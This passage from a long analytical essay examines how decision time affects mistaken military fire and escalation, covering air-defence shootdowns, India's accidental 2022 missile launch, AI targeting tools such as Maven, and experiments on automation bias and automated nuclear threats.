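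Canada rejected the idea that one operator was to blame. Nine other flights had left the airport that morning, four of them after the time Iran gives for the unit's last move. The same misalignment would have made those four also appear to come from the wrong direction, so the operator's commanders had several chances to notice the error. By Iran's account, military controllers had also cleared Flight 752 to start its engines 19 minutes before the operator detected it, so they knew it was an airliner even though the operator apparently did not.

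Canada was not neutral, because 55 of its citizens had died and it was seeking reparations. It also had no access to the crash site or the Iranian witnesses. But this part of its argument relies mainly on departure times that neither side disputes.

The operator may have had time to correct his mistake after firing. *Other Claims*, an extract from the Canadian investigators' report, says missile experts told the investigators that he could probably have stopped a missile from hitting by cutting off its radar guidance. The first missile took about 17 seconds to reach the airliner. He did not stop it, and he fired again 30 seconds after the first launch.

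### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The *Gettysburg* also fired at a second F/A-18, but the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind it.

A few hours earlier, the carrier's aircraft had attacked the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the crew then mistook the returning jets for more cruise missiles. The ship's friend-or-foe system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on duty did not know it was malfunctioning. The radar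 aircraft overhead also had problems.

According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the data network that shares aircraft positions had also been down for about three hours that evening. Some of the *Gettysburg*'s crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

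Investigators found that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it, according to Task & Purpose. The Navy removed him from command about a month after the shootdown. His superiors judged him on what he could have known, a harsher standard than Rogers faced in 1988, when superiors considered mainly what Rogers's crew had told him.

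U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough, and poor cohesion in the carrier group. It does not mention the equipment, but Navy officers told reporters that the friend-or-foe problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis.

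### Whether more time would have helped

| Case | What the system showed | Time before firing | Higher command | What investigators blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | A climbing aircraft, which the crew reported as descending | 7 minutes from detection; under 1 minute for the final choice | Reached, and agreed | Crew errors under stress, none of them culpable; Iran |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile (wrong) | About 1 minute available | Only through another battery | Criteria, rules, training, links and transponder (UK); transponder (US) |
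| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile (wrong) | Unknown | Ordered launchers to "ready" | Automatic operation and too much trust in it |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An aircraft approaching from the wrong direction | 43 seconds from detection | Message failed, by Iran's account | Operator (Iran); command and open airspace (Canada) |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Friendly jets as unidentified | Unknown | No cease-fire order for almost 5 minutes | Captain, crew, training and faulty equipment |

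The Tornado is the clearest case in which a longer wait would probably have prevented the shootdown, because new evidence was about to arrive without anyone having to look for it. On the *Vincennes*, the evidence was already on the console, so another 30 seconds would have helped only if the adviser had used them to look at it. He trusted his colleagues over a machine that was right, so his failure was not quite automation bias.

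The operator in Tehran might have avoided the mistake by waiting for an answer, though nobody knows how long the communications failure would have lasted. His commanders had far more time and could have found the misaligned unit or closed the airspace hours before the airliner took off. The *Gettysburg*'s crew and commanders likewise had weeks to deal with unreliable equipment. Both groups left the problem to someone who had very little time to decide.

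Investigators study crews who fired by mistake much more closely than crews who fired just as quickly and were right, so these cases cannot show how often quick decisions to fire are wrong. Holding fire can also be deadly. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired at it. Afterwards, the United States made clear to its captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Captain Will Rogers was operating under those rules when his ship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988.

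### How governments responded to the shootdowns

The Patriot and *Gettysburg* shootdowns carried little risk of escalation because the victims were on the same side as the people who fired. The shootdown of Flight 752 was more dangerous because Iran was expecting an American attack and the operator thought he was firing at an American missile. But he did not hit anything American, and the states whose citizens died sought an admission and compensation. Iran denied for three days that it had shot the aircraft down.

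Iran had more reason to retaliate in 1988, since the airliner was its own and its boats had been fighting the *Vincennes* that morning. It took its case to the United Nations Security Council and then to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay compensation to the victims' families. Iranian leaders did not accept that the shootdown was an accident. Some historians think they mistook it for a sign that the United States was about to enter the war on Iraq's side, and that this mistake helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire two weeks later.

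The facts took weeks to come out. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared US Admiral Crowe's first public statement with the inquiry's findings. Crowe had said that the airliner was diving, was flying at more than 500 miles an hour and was outside its usual corridor, but it was climbing, flying more slowly and inside the corridor. A government that had to choose its response on the first day would have relied on a false account, even if it had trusted Crowe completely.

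Russia took more than nine months to explain its part in the crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight on 25 December 2024, which killed 38 people. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. Azerbaijan had pressed for an admission through diplomacy.

### India's accidental launch, March 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, crashed near the town of Mian Channu and killed nobody. The incident is a better test of escalation than the shootdowns, because a nuclear-armed state had fired a missile into a nuclear-armed rival's territory.

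Pakistan's military said that its radars detected the missile while it was still over India, and that it flew for just under seven minutes, more than three of them over Pakistan. The two countries have a hotline between the generals who direct their military operations, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan. Pakistan announced the incident the next day. India admitted the launch on 11 March and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August, it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure.

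About a week after the launch, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. That is plausible because India had fired only one missile, it hit nothing of military value, and there was no crisis between the two countries. Their armies had been observing a renewed ceasefire in Kashmir for a year.

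Pakistan's restraint is encouraging, but it does not show that seven minutes was enough time to understand what was happening. Much of the evidence that the launch was an accident came later. In effect, Pakistan waited for the missile to land and then investigated. It could confirm that the missile had no warhead only after the impact, and India took two days to explain the launch.

### A Pakistani claim about May 2025

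India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 10 May, India attacked several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the army's headquarters and to the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in a television interview that July that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile flying towards Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. He added that people on the Pakistani side could have misunderstood the attack and started a nuclear war. Sanaullah was a politician who had not watched the radar himself, and his figure supported Pakistan's argument that India had behaved recklessly.

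A figure of 30 to 45 seconds is at least physically possible. India's BrahMos cruise missile, which Sanaullah named, flies at nearly three times the speed of sound and covers roughly 30 to 40 kilometres in that time. A radar might first detect a low-flying missile at about that distance. But the missile would already have been in the air for several minutes, so 30 to 45 seconds would be the time left after a late detection, not the whole flight time.

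A longer warning would not have revealed what kind of warhead the missile carried, because radar can show a missile's speed and course but not its warhead type. The resolution time therefore lasted until impact. With a few more minutes, officers could have called India or considered whether a nuclear attack made sense, but they would still have had to judge India's intentions without identifying the warhead.

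Pakistan retaliated with conventional weapons within hours, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire that afternoon after their generals spoke on the hotline. Pakistani leaders therefore had much less time to decide than in 2022. They had also been preparing to retaliate since India's first strikes on 7 May, so the speed of their response is weak evidence of how they would react to a single unexplained missile.

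### If the response were also automatic

Air-defence mistakes have killed hundreds of people within minutes, but governments have usually had hours or days to decide what to do next. They had this time because the systems that fired were not connected to systems that would retaliate, so a person had to learn of the event, interpret it and order a response. After India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, Pakistan received most of the evidence that favoured restraint during this time.

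Suppose Pakistan had instead connected its radars to a system that fired back at the source of any missile it had tracked over Pakistani territory for one minute. The Indian missile was over Pakistan for more than three minutes, so the system would have fired before the missile crashed. India would then have faced a real attack, possibly before its leaders knew about the accident. If India's response had also been automatic, the two countries could have exchanged fire before anyone used the hotline.

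A mistake by one air-defence unit could also spread through such a network. By Iran's account, the operator's false report in Tehran did not reach his commanders. If the connection had worked and software had treated each unit's report as fact, the network could have recorded an airliner leaving Tehran as an American cruise missile. The launch of two interceptors would then have looked like further evidence of an attack.

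People could try to stop an automatic response, but this can be slow, as it was on the *Gettysburg*. Someone had called for the firing to stop, but almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order, even though the voice circuit was working. By comparison, the accidentally launched Indian missile's entire flight lasted less than seven minutes.

Programmers could write a rule to ignore a single missile, and an automated system with that rule would not have retaliated in 2022. But the same rule would let an enemy fire one missile without an immediate response, and Russian planners long feared that a nuclear attack would begin that way. In 2022, Pakistani officials could consider that relations with India were calm. Software would also need a way to judge whether the two countries were in a crisis, and during one it would be more likely to treat an accident as an attack.

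## Machine recommendations in current military use

Most AI systems that now help armed forces choose targets or plan attacks make recommendations that a person approves or rejects. Decision time begins when the recommendation appears. Military officials usually publish the processing time before that point instead, so their claims about speed are weak evidence of how carefully anyone checks the recommendation.

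### Air Force trials against human planners

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three two-week trials in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second, teams had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Six companies and an Air Force unit watched officers do this by hand, then wrote software for it. Teams with the software then competed against teams without it.

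Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who took part in the Air Force's AI targeting tests, gives the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options would not have worked, such as using a weapon with an infrared sensor against a target under cloud.

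In the Air Force's own press release, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, Henley (2025) claims that the software produced 30 times as many options as people did, while Claude's figures imply about three times as many. Henley and Claude may have been describing different tools. Henley also reports that the software was as accurate as people, and adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

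Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem, about three times as long as people took to write their own. In practice officers would look only at the first few, so the software's ordering would determine which solutions they considered.

The third trial, in September 2025, covered whole plans, such as a bomber's route with its refuelling and protection. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Of the plans from the best tools, 97 percent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

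That comparison is between the best software and typical people. The Air Force gave no average for all the tools and did not explain who judged the plans. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, which had caused errors in the second trial, so staff added airfield closures and delays by hand. One lieutenant called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Officers still had to finish such plans and choose among them, and the published times exclude that work.

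### Army exercises and the Maven system

After Project Convergence, a 2020 exercise in the Arizona desert, US Army leaders said that software had cut the time between detecting a target and directing a weapon at it from about 20 minutes to about 20 seconds.

The Maven Smart System is in much wider use. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. Image-recognition software finds possible targets in satellite pictures or drone video and draws a box around each. A user selects one, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Staff previously had to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

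Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) quotes the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies Maven's image analysis, as saying that one unit's time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from hours to minutes in an exercise. The article gives no exact times.

| Trial | Source of the figure | What the clock covered | People alone | With software | Usable recommendations |
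|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, 2025 | Participating general; Air Force | Producing options for a strike | 16 minutes | About 8 seconds | Similar to people's; 70% for one algorithm |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Air Force | Producing a battle plan | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best tools, 48% for people |
| Project Convergence, 2020 | Army | Detecting a target to directing a weapon at it | About 20 minutes | About 20 seconds | None given |
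| Maven exercise, 2025 | Agency director | Sensing to engagement | Hours | Minutes | None given |

These figures all come from organisations that were developing or promoting the software. Probasco (2024) gives a partly independent account in *Building the Tech Coalition*, based on interviews with soldiers and contractors and observation of one exercise. She reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 that the United States used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This measures labour saved, and she does not say how the cells' performance was compared.

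Army leaders hope that units will make 1,000 decisions an hour to attack or dismiss a target, a goal that reports sometimes present as already achieved. If 20 people shared that work equally and each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

Targeting can be made faster without reducing the time spent checking. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. That works out to less than two minutes of analysis per hour. Software could cut the hour to six minutes while keeping the same time for analysis, or even doubling it. Whether analysts get that time depends on how many more targets commanders then demand.

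Those minutes matter because Maven's image recognition makes many mistakes. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS says that Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer accuracy figure. These figures measure the accuracy of labels on a screen, and people are supposed to correct wrong labels before anyone attacks.

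### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known figure for how long people spend checking a machine's recommendations comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's report on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. They said that early in the war officers spent about 20 seconds on a marked person before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. An internal check of a few hundred cases had found that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

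At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of the people on it were not militants, though the military did not attack everyone on the list. Checking a target's sex, whether for 20 seconds or two minutes, would have caught very few of these errors, because most would have been men wrongly marked as militants.

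The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that attacking it is lawful. Officers could often have rushed this examination even if the rules required it. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous officers' recollections, and neither they nor the military have published records of how long the examinations took.

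The officers attributed this haste to pressure from commanders to produce more targets. By their account, the targets' speed did not force it, because the military often attacked people at home at night and could have hours to strike.

### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. Israel largely ended its strikes in April, but the American war was still under way in December, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump denies reported plan to sack ‘bad ass’ Hegseth as defense secretary*.

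The average rate of attack was one target every 86 seconds. This rate does not measure how long anyone examined each target, because staff had selected many of the targets before the war and different teams could work at the same time.

At a conference in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that in the campaign Maven combined data from radar, satellites, drones and intercepted communications, found the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when (The New Indian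 Express, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*).

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as a naval facility.

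The targeting database had been out of date for years before the school strike in Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the database. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but none of them updated the database.

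Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation also told reporters that the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. They said the Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and that no one from those teams reviewed the site. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. Some staff also expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a separate account from CNN's sources, who said that the targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that senior officers ignored them for "expediency".

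If the first account is right, staff relied too much on the software. This resembles automation bias, except that they were trusting the absence of a warning. If CNN's sources are right, staff received a warning and overrode it. Both accounts could be true, of different people. Palantir, which builds Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

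Earlier reports had played down the role of AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that the school was a fixed site already in the database. These reports are fairly consistent with the later ones, because relying on software to catch an old mistake is different from letting it choose the target. No reporting shows that AI selected the school or decided to attack it.

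The building could not move, so the deadline came from the plan for a massive first day. Checking the building would have been quick, since recent satellite images showed a playground and a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But reviewers had missed the error for years without such a deadline, so a few more hours might have changed nothing unless someone had used them to look at new images or call in a civilian-harm team.

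Nobody outside the government can yet check these accounts against the investigation's report. In October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

### AI in missile warning and nuclear command

AI use is much less advanced in nuclear forces. Scharre and Depp (2026) told War on the Rocks in June that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on some uses, such as protecting nuclear command and control from cyberattack, but planning, intelligence analysis and office work had priority.

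American commanders have two main uses for such software in warning. The first is to combine data from many sensors. In 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, told reporters that trials of this use could reveal an opponent's preparations days in advance, rather than the minutes or hours commanders were used to. The software looked for changes such as unusual numbers of vehicles at a base. Such signs could give leaders much more time to decide, but would not show what the opponent intended. An error in a program that processed both satellite and radar data could also make the two appear to agree, so officers would still need to see each sensor's data separately, as they could in November 1979.

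The other use is to reject false tracks before they reach an officer. In the hypothetical crisis described earlier, with ten false alarms and a six-minute window, removing nine of the alarms would cut the chance that at least one is still unresolved after six minutes from 89 percent to 20 percent. This assumes the software removes easy and difficult alarms equally often. If it mainly removes those that staff would have dismissed within a minute, the risk will hardly change.

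A filter can also discard real objects. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, NORAD relaxed the radar settings that screened out small, slow objects. It then detected more of them, and fighters shot down three in three days. President Joe Biden later said that they were most likely private or research balloons. The radar filter was ordinary software, but any AI filter would also have to trade missed objects against false alarms. Engineers could train one on thousands of real test launches, but they would have no data from a real nuclear attack.

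Outsiders know much less about Russia and China. Russia still has Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating if an attack kills the leadership. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). A small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that broadcast the order to fire once the leadership had activated the system, sensors had detected nuclear explosions, and communications with the leaders had failed. Soviet leaders considered a version without the crew and rejected it. Perimeter is older than modern AI, and it may reduce the pressure to launch on warning, because leaders who trust it can wait. There is no public information on how far Russia now uses machine learning to interpret its warning data.

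China is building sensors that would let it respond faster to a missile attack. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a ballistic missile within 90 seconds of launch, and a command centre can receive the alert within three to four minutes. The Pentagon thinks China wants to be able to launch its own missiles before incoming warheads land. Those times are for satellites and communications, and don't show what part AI plays. Scharre and Depp note that China agreed publicly with the United States in November 2024 that people must keep control of nuclear weapons, which does not rule out using AI to produce the warnings those people receive.

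### From faster targeting to a more dangerous crisis

The timings from Maven and DASH measure how quickly staff can carry out a decision to fight. Crisis stability depends on how leaders decide whether to fight, and a government with a very fast targeting cell can still deliberate for weeks. The Iran campaign is poor evidence on this point, because the 1,000 strikes came after the United States and Israel had chosen to start it.

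Speed could still have influenced the decision to attack. If leaders attacked, or attacked sooner, because they believed that software would let them destroy so much in a day, faster targeting would have made a first strike more tempting, as the theory predicts. Showing this would require records of what Maven's users promised the President and how much those promises influenced him. Reporters have so far focused on how staff picked the targets.

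The effect on other governments is at least as important. Researchers would have to show that a government expecting such an attack had shortened its own decision time, for example by delegating launch authority, and that its commanders then had too little time to check a warning. A 2022 North Korean law, which calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system, is an example of the kind of change to look for. But North Korea has feared an attack on its leaders for decades, and it passed the law more than three years before the Iran campaign, so the law is weak evidence about AI.

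Faster software could make a crisis safer if staff spent the saved time on checking. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and one person familiar with the feature told Bloomberg that it had already found anomalies. The military could measure the benefit by putting known errors into practice target lists and recording how many of the errors officers catch at different speeds, with and without the software.

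## Experiments and war games with people

Researchers can test the effect of decision time directly by giving people the same warning and randomly assigning them different deadlines. If the groups are large, any difference in how often they fire is probably due to the deadline. Few researchers have done this with decisions about war. Most gave everyone a similar short deadline and varied something else, such as the source of advice. Their results show how people behave when hurried, but not how that behavior would change with more time.

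### Fifteen minutes as president

The closest imitation of a nuclear launch decision is *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. The "biscuit" is the card with the President's identification codes. The participant plays the President. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes how an alarm sounds, an officer takes the President to a secure facility, and a clock starts counting down from 15 minutes. Strategic Command warns the President to decide before the time runs out. There are three options, and IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* puts the expected deaths from the retaliatory strikes at between 5 and 45 million.

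Weiner and Kütt collected their data from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, their partner on the project. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. In the Guardian's *15 minutes to save the world*, Kütt says that very few people chose not to respond. Most participants therefore seem to have retaliated, but the evidence for this is a remark to a journalist, not a measured rate. Other researchers could count the launches using Weiner and Kütt's data set *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025), which contains transcripts of what participants did and of interviews afterwards.

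In a seminar abstract from the Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt describe their work as one experiment and two controlled observations. They say the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as American nuclear policy assumes. The experiment may have varied the list of options, since Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, mention a manuscript by Weiner, Kütt and others on how the available choices affect nuclear decisions. Accounts of the simulation mention only one time limit, 15 minutes.

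Without a comparison group that had more time, such as 30 minutes, nobody can tell how much time pressure contributed to the launches. The options could matter just as much. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a study of the psychology of nuclear decisions, explains that an option people would otherwise reject can seem attractive beside a worse one. A strike that kills 5 million people may look moderate next to one that kills 45 million. Participants may also have assumed that a president is supposed to retaliate, especially with Strategic Command pressing for an answer.

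Fifteen minutes is also generous, since a real President might have less than 10.

### Advice on identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether pictures showed their own military's aircraft or an enemy's. Participants could tell the two apart by the shape of the wings and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft.

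In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI system or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was highest, at 29 percent, for people with a middling familiarity with AI, compared with 19 percent for those with the least and 22 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge makes them aware of its limits. Not every change of answer was automation bias, because the advice was often right.

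Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This is weak evidence about the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds also used pictures that completely hid one of the identifying features, and they always came after the easier rounds. The time limit applied to the first identification, before the advice appeared, so Horowitz and Kahn limited the time people had to form their own view, not the time between a machine's recommendation and the response to it.

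Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9 percent. These figures include rounds in which the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the predicted chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

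Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The gap in caution remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the two groups also took part three years apart.

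Their figure of about 45 percent for how often both groups rejected correct AI advice is probably too high. The number of rounds they counted is roughly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include many in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. Participants who kept their answer in those rounds would have been counted as rejecting the advice.

The cadets are more like real operators than the general public is, but they were still judging pictures in a survey. Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds to compare the groups' errors, so their results do not show whether the cadets' advantage would persist under a shorter deadline.

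### Halving the time to check

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey varied decision time in a civilian task. They had people screen X-ray images of luggage with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some worked alone, while others had advice from either a more reliable or a less reliable automated system.

In the first experiment, people with an automated system saw its advice before they inspected the image. The shorter time made decisions worse with or without the system. In the second, they inspected the image before they saw the advice, and the shorter time harmed only the decisions of people working alone. Advice can therefore compensate for some lost time, but in these experiments it did so only when people had inspected the image first.

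People who received the automated system's advice still mostly performed worse than the system would have alone. Having a person check a machine's output can reduce accuracy if the person overrules the machine when it is right. Designers therefore cannot assume that a human check is useful just because someone has time to make it. The result does not justify removing people from decisions about weapons, because a luggage scanner's errors are easier to measure in advance than those of a missile-warning system in a crisis.

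### Taking over from automation

A human on the loop must notice and understand a problem before deciding whether to stop the machine. Much of the laboratory evidence on how long this takes comes from driving, where a car may ask an inattentive person to take control. *What Do We Tell Drivers* (Casner, 2019) draws on 40 years of research on automation in aircraft and cars to propose what drivers should know before using a partly automated car.

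In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured how quickly people understand a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. After each clip, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

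The equivalent military task might be to notice an aircraft and then work out whether it is climbing or descending. Someone who has just looked up at a display may know where all the aircraft are well before understanding what they are doing.

People can take control much sooner than they can understand the situation. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds of warning. Drivers with 5 seconds reacted sooner but less well, so measuring only reaction time would make the shorter warning look better.

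Individuals also differ greatly in how quickly they respond. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and were slower if they had been doing something else. An average would be a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give, because a system that allowed 10 seconds would not give the slowest people enough time to take over.

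These times do not transfer directly to air defence. Trained officers may understand a familiar display faster than drivers understand a road, but they often also need information from another unit. The studies do support a general doubt that a few seconds is enough time for someone to decide whether to override a weapon. A ship's crew might have six seconds to respond to a close missile, which is less time than Lu and colleagues' participants needed to get the full benefit of looking at a simple road.

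### Threats that carry themselves out

A government might deliberately remove people from a launch decision because an enemy may take a threat more seriously if nobody can back out of it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea in surveys of the British public (800 and about 1,060 people) and of 117 British Members of Parliament. Participants read about a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin first gave NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

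In a second version of the story, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon immediately if NATO launched any. In one variant he kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Each member of the public read one variant, and MPs read both.

In the first public survey, people who read about the automated system put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat about 12 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide. About 20 percent of the first group strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11 percent of the second. The second survey used milder wording that did not stress that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents again found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was not statistically significant.

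MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent with or without automation, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when facing a machine that nobody could bargain with, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The evidence that automation makes a threat more effective is therefore suggestive but inconsistent, and it comes from survey answers rather than decisions made in a real crisis.

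Automation can make a threat more credible by removing the leader's chance to hesitate after an enemy crosses a red line. It can also make the threat more dangerous, because the leader can no longer hesitate when a sensor wrongly reports a crossing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy has a 20 percent chance of crossing the line when a leader controls the launch, and that the leader would respond to a crossing by launching 40 percent of the time. If the enemy holds back, there is a 5 percent chance of a false report of a crossing, and the leader would launch on 2 percent of such reports. The overall chance of a nuclear launch is then about 8.1 percent, almost all of it from real crossings.

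An automated system that launches on 95 percent of reports, true or false, might frighten the enemy enough to cut the chance of a crossing from 20 to 10 percent, but the chance of a launch would still rise to about 13.8 percent. The chance of a crossing would have to fall below 4 percent to leave the overall danger unchanged. A leader could consider the threat a success because the enemy usually gave way, even though the threat had made nuclear war more likely.

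In the first survey, members of the public put the risk of an accidental launch about 13 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. MPs saw little difference, with average estimates of 28 percent for the automated system and 26 percent with Putin in control. Leaders who share the MPs' view may expect automation to give them bargaining power at little added risk.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of decision time, because both threats were of an immediate launch. Schwartz and Horowitz varied who would make the decision but not how long that person would have to check a report.

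### War games with autonomous weapons

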